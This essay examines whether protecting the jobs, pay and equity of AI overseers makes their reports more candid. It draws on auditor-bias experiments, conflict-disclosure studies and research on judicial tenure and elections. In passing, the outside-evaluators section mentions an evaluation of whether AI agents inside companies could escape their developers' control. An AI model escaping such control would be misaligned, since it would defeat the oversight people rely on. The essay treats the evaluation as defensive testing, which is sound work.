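# Job and Financial Security of AI Overseers as a Condition for Candid Oversight

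## Who oversees AI developers and what they stand to lose

AI oversight means judging whether AI systems and the companies that develop them are safe. Before a company releases a model, testers try to find out whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users. Oversight also covers how well the company guards its models against theft, who approves releases, and on what evidence. Four groups, all called "overseers" here, do most of this work: safety staff inside the AI companies, outside evaluators, board members and trustees, and regulators.

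Many overseers depend financially on the company they judge, or on someone else who would prefer a favourable answer. The company may pay their salary or issue the shares that make up most of their savings. It may decide whether they get to test the next model, or be their most likely next employer. This gives them a reason to be less candid, where candour means reporting one's real judgment, including the unwelcome parts, to people who can act on it. One proposed remedy is security, which means protecting an overseer's job, pay, shares and future employment from loss when the judgment is unwelcome. Other fields have long used versions of this. Many judges hold office until a fixed age or for life, and financial auditors are not allowed to own shares in the companies they audit. Whether similar protections would work for AI oversight depends on what each group of overseers stands to lose,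 which varies considerably.

### Safety staff inside the companies

Internal safety staff test for dangerous abilities, write the safety reports that accompany a release, and advise on whether the release should happen. They see more than anyone outside the company, but they are also the most exposed, because a single employer pays them, sets their tasks and can dismiss them. In nearly every US state, employment is at will by default, so either side may end it at any time without giving a reason, unless the real reason is one the law prohibits, such as racial discrimination. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and the two sides dispute why.

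Employees may still depend on a company for money after they leave. Employers usually pay severance in exchange for a signed promise not to sue. The same papers may include a non-disparagement agreement, in which the employee promises not to criticise the company, and this can cover even true criticism. These agreements matter for oversight because someone who has just left knows a lot and no longer has a job there to lose. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made even the shares that people had already earned depend on signing.

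Overseers employed by AI companies stand to lose mainly their equity, which means shares in the company or rights to shares. AI companies grant equity in two main forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, so it gains value as the company does. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually staying for a set time. Promised equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule that often lasts about four years. An employee who leaves or loses the job normally loses whatever has not yet vested.

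Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because there is no public market for them. Staff can sometimes do so through a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy some of their shares at a set price. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing one in February 2026. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An employee who sold shares in the spring, perhaps to judge the company more independently, would have missed much of the rise from $350 billion.

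Anthropic's listing made it clearer how much money its employees could stand to lose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) takes the roughly 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units listed in the company's final prospectus and multiplies them by the offer price of $83. The total averages about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before taxes and the cost of exercising the options (on average $2.91 a share). Individual holdings may be very different from this average, since the prospectus does not show how the awards are divided among workers. The distribution is surely lopsided, as Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that at least 400 early hires will each be worth $100 million or more. The safety staff's holdings are not public.

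Still, the average holding at Anthropic equals more than thirty years of compensation, based on the cost of about $107,000 per employee per month that Kabir (2026) gives in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Equity is also large at OpenAI, where stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per worker across a staff of some 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. The article cites a Wall Street Journal comparison in which OpenAI's average was 34 times the typical level at 18 other large technology companies before they went public.

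An overseer with holdings like these can lose money through dismissal or a fall in the share price. Dismissed overseers lose their unvested stock. As EconoTimes notes, Anthropic's restricted stock units had not met their service condition on November 19, 2026, and at the offer price those units come to about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee on average. A fall in the share price hurts even overseers whose jobs are safe. If the price drops by a tenth, the average holding shrinks by about $4.4 million. Selling protects them only partly because, as Fore reports, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings.

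*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short essay, argues that nearly all AI company staff receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Because that equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, the essay argues, roughly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm would lose a great deal of money by doing so. It proposes that companies remove this conflict by paying those people in cash. The essay identifies a motive but gives no case of an evaluator whose judgment was biased by it. Even with cash pay, the company could still dismiss evaluators at will.

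### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are organisations, mostly small non-profits, that test models or examine a company's own safety arguments. METR, one of the best known, recently ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside AI companies could escape their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Why donate?*.

In finance, the standard worry about evaluators is payer dependence, meaning that the party they judge chooses and pays them. This worry applies only in part to AI evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, reports that evaluators generally live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it makes significant free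 use of the companies' models.

Developers have stronger leverage over evaluators through their control of access. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. Brundage and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers take part voluntarily, negotiate each contract separately and in confidence, and have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of results. A developer can respond to unwelcome findings by not inviting the organisation back, without anyone being fired. Brundage and colleagues infer that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to soften findings that could lose them access to the next model. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and of Apollo Research, another evaluator, who should know these negotiations first-hand. They would also benefit from more demand for audits, and they describe the pressure in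 general terms, without identifying a report that someone softened.

Many of the people qualified to audit an AI company used to work at one and still hold its shares, which they may be unable to sell while it is private. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They don't recommend barring all shareholders because that could leave too few auditors. Evaluators may also have a future job at stake. METR has to hire people who might otherwise join the AI companies, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. The company an evaluator is examining is often a plausible next employer at much higher pay.

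### Board members and trustees

A board of directors judges the company as a whole. It can appoint and remove the chief executive and, in principle, stop a release. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out, and the company pays directors a fee, often partly in shares. Directors and shareholders both gain when the share price rises.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees are to be "financially disinterested". The trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic rights but generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders can decide most other questions through a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote.

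The word "disinterested" applies to the trustees, but not to everyone on the board. Two board members, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, are co-founders, and Fore puts each co-founder's fortune at about $19.9 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees to override the trust if they act together. If that is right, people whose wealth depends on the share price can overrule people chosen for having no stake in it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a sound governance body than an AI safety body. Trustees with no financial ties can still lack the knowledge or inclination to object to a dangerous model.

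### Regulators and government testers

Governments have begun to employ their own overseers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, sometimes before release. The European AI Office supervises developers under the European Union's AI Act. Taxpayers fund these bodies, and elected politicians, or officials who answer to them, appoint their heads. The British institute is large for the field, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

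AI companies cannot dismiss civil servants, and civil servants' salaries do not depend on a company's share price. But a minister who has promised growth from AI has a stake in a regulator's verdict, and controls the regulator's budget and top appointment. Government testers also share some of private testers' problems with access, since much pre-release testing depends on the developers' consent. Regulators have their next job to consider too. Brundage and colleagues observe that government agencies often cannot match private salaries or keep their specialists. The AI industry is an obvious employer for those who leave. People call this movement between an overseeing body and the industry it oversees the revolving door.

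### The argument in four premises

The case for giving overseers more security rests on four claims.

1. Overseers depend on those they judge, or on others with a stake in the verdict.
2. This dependence changes what they report.
3. Reducing the dependence makes their reports franker.
4. The gain in candour outweighs the costs.

The facts above are strong evidence of dependence, at least for internal staff, but much weaker evidence that dependence changes what they report. People with a strong motive to stay quiet may still speak up, and those who take safety jobs may well be unusually stubborn about safety. In aviation, before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the US regulator let Boeing employees certify parts of the aircraft on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of those employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29%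 feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. These surveys are good evidence of pressure, but finding out how many concerns went unreported because of it would require comparing what the employees knew with what they wrote down.

Even if dependence distorts overseers' reports, removing it would not necessarily correct them. A safety researcher who moves from shares to cash still has the same manager and the same friends at work. If a company selected its evaluators for their agreeable views, protecting their jobs would keep people with those views in place. Determining whether security changes behaviour requires evidence from cases where someone changed the terms of an overseer's employment or pay.

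A rule that protects candid overseers from dismissal will also protect incompetent ones. Matching equity in a leading AI company with cash would be expensive, and an evaluator who declined the equity without that cash would give up a large sum to remain independent. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay outside auditors directly, including payment by insurers and industry-wide levies. They find little evidence on how well these alternatives work and do not yet recommend any of them.

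### What "condition" could mean

To call security a condition for candid oversight could mean three quite different things.

An oversight system that needs frank reports every week, from ordinary employees, about small doubts as well as scandals, may be unable to run without job and financial security, even if a few brave people will always speak. This claim is harder to dismiss than the literal reading of security as a condition for candor, which is that overseers are never candid without it. Whistleblowers in many industries have refuted that reading by reporting frankly when they had everything to lose.

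Calling security a condition for candid oversight could also mean that security is sufficient, so that a protected overseer will be candid. A protected overseer who stays silent or judges too kindly would be a counterexample. Such a person may like the people involved, believe in the company, or have had no access to the model or the relevant data.

The most modest reading is that security makes an overseer more likely to be candid, given the same access, skill and convictions. Individual stories can't confirm or refute this claim about likelihood, which allows for brave employees without protection and timid ones with it. Testing it requires comparing similar overseers under different terms, or the same overseers before and after their terms changed. The third premise needs only this reading, but the fourth also needs some idea of how much security helps, since a small gain in candour might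 not justify a large sacrifice.

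## What candour is, and how pressure turns into silence or bias

Comparing overseers who work under different terms requires a way to tell whether their reports are candid. A report is candid if it gives the overseer's real and full judgment to people who can act on it. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous but writes that it is safe is not being candid. Neither is one who lists the nine tests a model passed and leaves out the one it failed, even though every sentence in the report is true. An evaluator who shares her real judgment only with a friend on another team is not being candid either, because the friend has no power to hold back the release.

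British legislators have been trying to write a similar duty into law through the Hillsborough Law, which the House of Commons passed in July 2026. The bill is named after a 1989 crush at a football stadium that killed 97 people, after which the police covered up their mistakes and blamed the fans. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reports that the bill obliges public officials to tell the truth about public tragedies, whatever this does to their reputation. Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026) describes it as a duty to act with "transparency and frankness". The bill mainly concerns what officials say after a disaster, whereas AI overseers mostly have to speak before anything has gone wrong, when the evidence is thinner and they can more easily persuade themselves that there is nothing to say.

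### Candour, accuracy, courage and independence

Suppose an evaluator spends two weeks trying to get a model to help make a biological weapon, gets nothing useful, and reports that. A month later someone else finds a way. The evaluator was wrong, but she was candid unless she privately thought two weeks was too short and didn't say so, because how confident she is is part of her judgment. A mistake is therefore poor evidence that someone wasn't candid. A body that approved a harmful model may have hidden its doubts or may never have had any, and finding out which would require a record of what its staff believed at the time.

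Courage is the willingness to accept a loss for speaking up. An overseer whose job is at risk needs a lot of it to be candid. Security removes most of that need, and its purpose is to make candour possible for people of ordinary courage.

Independence is a feature of an overseer's position. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, issued an independence standard for auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's financial reports. Under it, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) discuss this standard in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, a review of why auditing failed at companies such as Enron. Meeting the standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for an auditor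 to report everything, including bad news. Independence is much easier to check from outside than candour, which is probably why rules tend to require independence instead.

A safety researcher who reports everything inside the company and nothing outside it is a harder case. She has been candid if she has told someone with the authority to fix the problem and that person is considering it in good faith. Candour doesn't require publication, which could do harm if the finding amounts to instructions for an attack. The Hillsborough bill has a similar arrangement. According to Lawless, it covers the intelligence services but gives them a "secure process" for disclosing information that could affect national security.

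But if the managers she told are responsible for the problem or have decided to ignore it, only the board or a regulator can still act. Keeping quiet towards them is then silence, even if a contract or the fear of a lawsuit explains it. Similarly, an evaluator who gives the company her full findings but publishes a softened summary has been candid only with the company. She could avoid this by stating in the summary that she has left something out.

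The most troublesome case is an overseer who sincerely believes what it is in her financial interest to believe. She holds shares in the company, has looked at the evidence, thinks the model is safe enough, and reports that. She is candid by the definition, and stretching the word to exclude her would hide the difference between silence and bias, which have different causes. Silence means knowing or suspecting a problem and not reporting it. Bias means forming a more favourable judgment than the evidence supports because one gains from it, often without noticing. Making it safer for a biased overseer to speak would produce the same mistaken report, because she is already saying what she believes.

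### When an overseer decides to speak

Silence involves a decision, and a simple model makes it easier to see what goes into it. An overseer who knows of a problem speaks if

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, *V* is the value she puts on that change, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *L* is her loss if it comes. *V* is in dollars so that the two sides are comparable. It is the most she would pay out of her own pocket to bring the change about for certain.

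Suppose a report has a 20% chance of costing her $300,000 in pay and unvested shares, for an expected cost of $60,000. If she thinks the report has a 5% chance of changing the outcome, she speaks only if 5% of *V* is more than $60,000, so she must value the change at more than $1.2 million. These figures are invented but plausible for an industry where the average employee may hold millions in stock. Someone who believes that a model could kill thousands of people may well value stopping it that highly, but almost nobody would value correcting a colleague's careless test that much. So people in her position will probably speak about looming catastrophes and keep quiet about small doubts.

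If she thinks her suspicion has only a 50% chance of being right, and the warning is worth something only if it is, the threshold doubles to $2.4 million.

The threshold equals *qL*/*p*, so a company or a legislature can lower it either by making retaliation rarer or less harmful to her, which reduces her expected loss, or by giving her a better chance of being heard.

| Situation | Loss if retaliation comes | Chance of changing the outcome | She speaks if she values the change above |
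|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $300,000 | 5% | $1.2 million |
| Smaller loss | $75,000 | 5% | $300,000 |
| Better hearing | $300,000 | 20% | $300,000 |
| Both | $75,000 | 20% | $75,000 |

In this model, the chance of retaliation is 20% throughout. Getting overseers a better hearing, for example by giving safety staff a direct line to the board, may be easier than protecting their jobs. A better hearing also matters because, in the model, job protection gives an overseer no reason to speak if she is sure that nobody will listen. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, had an internal Professional Standards Group to keep its auditors honest. Moore and colleagues recount in their 2006 review that the firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Employees who see this happen will presumably expect speaking up to achieve less next time.

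An overseer who owns shares may also lose money if her warning is heeded. If the warning delays a release and the share price falls by a tenth, she loses $4.4 million on an average Anthropic holding, in addition to the earlier $1.2 million from retaliation. She would then have to value the change at more than $5.6 million for the warning to be worth giving. Complete protection from retaliation would remove only the $1.2 million.

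The model is crude because it leaves out people who would speak for the sake of their conscience whatever the odds, and people who would stay quiet to keep their friends. It also treats a loss today like a loss in ten years. Moore and colleagues point out that an auditor who objects disappoints people she sees every day and immediately loses income and standing, while one who goes along risks exposure that may never come and whose likelihood is hard to judge. People tend to gamble on a bigger loss rather than accept a certain one. If that holds for AI overseers, threatening them with penalties for silence may achieve less than the size of the penalties suggests.

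### How a stake distorts judgment

An overseer who sees no problem never reaches this decision. In a 2006 theoretical review that draws on earlier experiments, Moore and colleagues describe how she might come to see none, a process they call "moral seduction". In their account, pressures build up gradually, and most professionals slant their conclusions without being aware of it. People with a stake in a conclusion focus on the evidence for it, and when they can't ignore the evidence against it, they examine that evidence more critically. A safety tester who owns company shares might accept a reassuring result at once but rerun an alarming one three times, with a good reason for each rerun.

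The review also offers a hypothesis about how small concessions grow. In its hypothetical example, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would cast doubt on the auditor's earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it, and by the fourth the two are covering up the past together. If this is right, bias can turn into silence, because an auditor who began with an honest misjudgment ends up knowingly hiding violations.

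Bias of this kind leaves little trace. At hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo proving that auditors had knowingly compromised their judgment, and the industry's representatives replied that there was no evidence of even one audit tainted by consulting work. But an auditor who believes her own conclusion has nothing incriminating to write down. For the same reason, the lack of a documented case of an AI evaluator whose shares influenced a verdict means little. Bias that is hard to trace is also easy to allege, so the accusation needs some other kind of support.

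### Experiments on divided loyalty

Experimenters can look for bias by giving similar people the same facts but different loyalties. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five short cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. In each case, a company proposed a questionable accounting treatment and the rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%.

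That is about one extra approval in every twelve judgments. It came from a few words in a hypothetical case, with no money at stake and no client to face. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Still, the result isn't overwhelming, since chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time if loyalty had no effect. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant.

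The researchers also varied whether auditors worked out their own figure before or after seeing the company's. They expected auditors to be more lenient when they only had to approve someone else's figure, which is roughly the position of an AI evaluator reviewing a company's own safety argument. The order made no significant difference. Asking evaluators to form their own view first may still be sensible, but this experiment gives no evidence that it would help.

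The auditors might have written what they did out of loyalty, without believing it. To find out what people believed, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with 112 people each, mostly young adults recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an adviser to each. All four read the same information. The advisers first gave their clients a valuation, then gave the experimenter a private one. For the private valuation, the experimenter told them to be as impartial as they could and offered a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million.

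In the first of the two experiments, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although anyone who had only been talking up the client's side could have stopped when giving a private valuation. The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but not how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

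This experiment also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat $9, some received a share of the client's gains, and some had the prospect of more business if the client was pleased. The form of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even advisers on the flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring the client, leaned the client's way. In the other experiment, everyone received the flat fee, and the researchers varied how well the adviser and client knew each other, from never meeting to chatting for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The two sides' private valuations again differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, and closeness to the client made no significant difference.

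Changing how overseers are paid may therefore not cure bias by itself, since working for one side seems to have been enough to produce it. But the experiment was poorly suited to detecting an effect of money, because it spread 56 advisers over six combinations of side and pay, about nine people in each, and the sums were only a few dollars. Bias can evidently survive without a financial stake, but we can't learn from $9 fees whether a stake of several million dollars makes it worse. The participants also faced no punishment for a false report, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have repeated their public valuations in private just to be consistent.

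### Why disclosing a conflict may not help

An easier response is to let overseers keep their stake but disclose it, in the hope that people will discount their advice by the right amount. Brundage and colleagues' audit proposal relies on disclosure for everyone on the team except the lead auditor.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the details. The 147 participants, all students, were split into advisers and estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it from about three feet away for about ten seconds. Estimators earned more the closer their guesses were to the true value. One group of advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The other advisers earned more when their estimator guessed too high, and in half of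 these cases the estimator was told this in a note under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
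| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The gap between an adviser's advice and her private estimate is close to a direct measure of candour, and disclosure more than doubled that gap. Estimators discounted advice more when it came with a warning, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew and their earnings fell, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

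Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount their advice. They may also feel that misleading someone is fair once they have given a warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations. They found strong evidence that disclosure makes bias seem fairer, since participants judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it. The evidence on exaggeration was more mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice after disclosure, fearing that obvious exaggeration would backfire.

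The coin-jar experiment was flawed because people tended to underestimate what was in the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of real houses, gave everyone better information and kept the same pairs together for four rounds. Cain reports that advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 if the conflict was secret and $255,000 if they had to disclose it. Estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

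Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers gained if the other player chose the worse of two prize draws. Of the players who received the bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% when the adviser told them. They trusted the advice less, but refusing it felt like an accusation. The effect weakened when the information came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private. An official might feel similar pressure when he has to tell an evaluator he knows that the evaluator's shares make the report unreliable.

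Other experiments have produced results more favourable to disclosure, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that many of them make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. When bias is unintentional, neither the adviser nor the recipient knows how much to correct for. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers have to compete for clients. This is not reassuring for AI oversight if the clients are the developers, because an evaluator could win their business by being agreeable. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people discounted conflicted advice properly when they saw it side by side with advice from someone who had no conflict, both were labelled as such, and the bias was easy to see. A regulator could arrange for a second opinion, but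 making the bias easy to see would be harder because judgments about the safety of new models have no sale price to check them against.

### Protecting the job and removing the stake

Protection from dismissal can help an overseer who is afraid to say what they know, but it doesn't change what a shareholder would like to be true. For bias, the more promising remedy is to remove the stake, by paying overseers in cash or by keeping shareholders out of the evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, take this approach to the outside bodies that would verify AI systems. They want designers to expect bias even from well-meaning experts. They would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it, which is stricter than Brundage and colleagues'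 rule for lead auditors.

The example of the advisers on flat fees suggests that selling the shares may not be enough. Kalkar and colleagues cite a description of "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies, who share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Moore and colleagues conclude that removing partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate conflicts of interest. An outside evaluator might come close to having no such allegiance if someone other than the developer chose her, but an internal safety researcher can't, because she works for the company however she is paid.

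Leaving people in that position less room for judgment may help. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins, document and justify every later change, and report the planned tests separately from anything they tried afterwards. A tester could still rerun a test until an alarming result went away, but readers of the report could see that she had done so.

Detecting silence and detecting bias also require different evidence. Comparing what overseers believed with what they reported can reveal silence but not bias, because a biased overseer's private notes match the report. To detect bias, someone without the overseer's stake has to judge the same evidence, as the investor's auditors did.

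## Protection from removal: the evidence from judges

Judges are the best-studied example of people who do the same job with different levels of security. Some can never lose office over a ruling, others face the voters every few years, and all of them leave a public record that researchers can search for signs of pressure. The strongest protection combines security of tenure, which means that judges can lose office only for stated causes such as misconduct, with a salary that cannot be cut while they are in office.

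### How judges got their protection

Seventeenth-century English kings could appoint judges "during pleasure", meaning for as long as the king liked, and they dismissed several who displeased them. Parliament ended this practice in the Act of Settlement, which William III signed on 12 June 1701, as Cavendish recounts in *The Act of Settlement*. Most of the *Act of Settlement, 1701* concerns which Protestants could inherit the throne, but one short clause required that judges have settled salaries and keep their posts "quamdiu se bene gesserint", or as long as they behave well. Parliament could still have a judge removed, but only if both Houses asked for it. This moved the power of removal from one man, who often had an interest in the rulings, to two assemblies that had to act together. The clause took effect only in 1714, when the new royal line came to the throne, so it never bound William.

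Alexander Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 78*, defends a similar arrangement for the new American republic. He argues that courts are weak because the executive controls the army and the legislature controls the money, while judges have "merely judgment" and need the executive's help to get their rulings carried out. Yet judges may have to rule against both branches, because they must declare a law void if it conflicts with the constitution. Hamilton claims that judges who need reappointment will try to please whoever grants it. They would defer to the president or the legislature if that branch alone reappointed them, avoid offending either if both did, and court popularity if the voters did. He concludes that temporary appointments of any kind would be fatal to judges' independence.

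Hamilton's argument depends mostly on his claim about reappointment, which evidence could refute. He supports it with little beyond common sense and the example of Britain. He adds that legislators who expect resistance from the courts will moderate their bills in advance. If so, part of the benefit of secure judges would not appear in rulings. He also thinks that the few people with enough skill and integrity to be judges would hesitate to leave a lucrative legal practice for a temporary post. Hamilton considered recruitment a much less important point, but it may matter more for AI evaluators, given what AI companies pay.

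In his next essay, *The Federalist 79* (1788), Hamilton argues that judges' pay also needs protection because "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Under the Constitution, Congress may raise a judge's salary but not lower it. Hamilton explains that a permanently fixed salary wouldn't work because money may lose much of its value over a judge's lifetime. However, a Congress annoyed with the courts can still reduce judges' real pay by refusing to raise salaries with inflation.

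Hamilton also defends the lack of any rule for removing judges who can no longer do the job. Nobody knows how to measure mental ability, he argues, so such a rule would mostly give a judge's personal and party enemies an excuse to remove him. Congress can remove a judge only by impeachment, a trial for misconduct, so some incompetent judges stay in office. The skill of AI safety testers is also hard to measure, so a manager who wants to get rid of an inconvenient tester can usually find some shortcoming to cite.

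### Sentences before an election

The United States is a good place to test Hamilton's claim because most of its states make judges stand for election. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Huber and Gordon studied Pennsylvania, where trial judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. They expected judges to become harsher as the vote approached. Voters know very little about what judges do. They may hear about a man who committed another crime after a short sentence, but rarely about someone who spent too long in prison, so a judge who wants to keep her job has more to fear from leniency than from harshness.

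Huber and Gordon examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, robbery and rape in the 1990s. They controlled for the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's record and the sentence recommended by state guidelines. In one version they compared each judge only with herself at other points in her term, which rules out the explanation that harsher judges happened to be closer to a vote. Depending on the version, sentences just before a vote were 2.9 to 4.3 months longer than those at the start of a term, a large increase given that the median sentence was about a year. By their estimate, approaching elections added between 1,818 and 2,705 years of prison in these cases alone.

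Judges might also grow harsher with experience. When Huber and Gordon controlled for years on the bench, the effect shrank to between 1.5 and 2.4 months but remained statistically significant. Prosecutors' elections are a less likely explanation, because prosecutors serve four-year terms and judges in the same district face voters in different years.

These judges were in little danger of losing their jobs. In ten states with votes of this kind, only 52 of 4,588 judges lost between 1964 and 1998, according to a count cited by Shepherd (2009) in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* But judges may worry about even a small risk. In *The Influence of Re-Selection on Independent Decision Making in State Supreme Courts*, Timmer (2019) remembers a training session for new appellate judges where one speaker was Penny White, who had lost her seat on Tennessee's highest court in 1996 after the court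 reversed a death sentence. One such story could influence many judges who never come close to defeat. Huber and Gordon add that a perfectly effective threat never has to be carried out, so judges who are rarely removed could be completely independent or completely obedient. By the same reasoning, an AI company that hardly ever dismisses a safety researcher may have tolerant managers, or researchers who are careful not to upset them.

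Judges in Washington State stand for election every four years and may face a challenger, who must register by late July. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, analysed 18,447 cases of murder, rape, robbery and assault and found that sentences were about 10% (6.8 months) longer at the end of this cycle than at the beginning. Here too, most judges were fairly safe, since they faced a primary opponent in only 39 of 456 bids for re-election.

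Berdejó and Yuchtman also looked for the pattern where electoral pressure should be absent. They didn't find it among judges who were about to retire, or in sentences for less serious crimes, which newspapers seldom cover. Judges in neighbouring Oregon, where elections run on a different schedule, didn't follow Washington's pattern either. Sentences became sharply less severe once a judge's election cycle was over. These results would be hard to explain if judges weren't concerned about keeping their jobs.

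Much of the extra severity came from sentences above the range that the state's guidelines recommended. Judges went above the range in only about 6% of serious cases, but they did so 50% more often at the end of the cycle than at the beginning. Pressure evidently had the most effect where judges had discretion, which somewhat supports making AI evaluators commit to a plan before they start testing.

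The pattern may not be universal. In *Rules Versus Norms*, Dippel and Poyker (2021) collected sentences from ten states and found clear election cycles only in Washington, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, the three that earlier researchers had already studied. Even the Washington and Pennsylvania results were statistically significant under just one of two methods of calculating the margin of error. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In Dippel and Poyker's more recent data, Pennsylvania's judges added about 15 months, several times Huber and Gordon's figure.

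The other states, however, are only weak evidence of no effect. The estimate for Alabama was 4.4 months, slightly more than Washington's in the same analysis, but the true figure could easily lie anywhere between 22 months shorter and 30 months longer. The best predictor of a cycle was how often sitting judges faced a challenger, and the formal election rules explained much less. If the same is true of employment, a right of dismissal that everybody expects to stay unused may do little harm. It is difficult to tell from overseers' contracts whether they expect that.

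### When the government decides who stays

An AI company employs the people who judge it, whereas Pennsylvania's voters are not a party to the cases before the court. Shepherd's study is closer to the AI company's situation, because in some states the governor or the legislature decides whether a judge gets another term, and the government is often a party in court. Shepherd used records of almost every state supreme court decision from 1995 to 1998, covering more than 28,000 cases and over 470 judges. She compared how often judges voted for the government, controlling for their politics, the kind of case and the conservatism of the state.

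Shepherd found that judges who needed reappointment were more likely to side with the government than judges who kept their posts in other ways, and that the tendency grew as reappointment approached. Where the governor decided on reappointment, the tendency disappeared among judges in their last term before compulsory retirement. She calls the differences consistent but not large. She could not measure whether the government deserved to win, which is the most important influence on a verdict, and she found only weak evidence that judges who needed reappointment were more reluctant to strike down laws. Still, the government presumably doesn't have better cases when a judge's term is about to end, so the timing is hard to explain by merit alone.

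In a companion paper, *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* (2009), Shepherd found that judges voted more conservatively when Republicans would decide on their next term and more liberally when Democrats would. Their votes shifted when the politics of those deciding changed. Judges with permanent tenure, or in their last term, did not respond in the same way. The American Constitution Society's *Partisan Justice* reports a similar result for campaign money. Elected judges favoured their own party more in election cases as the party's campaign contributions grew, but this influence largely disappeared when they did not face re-election.

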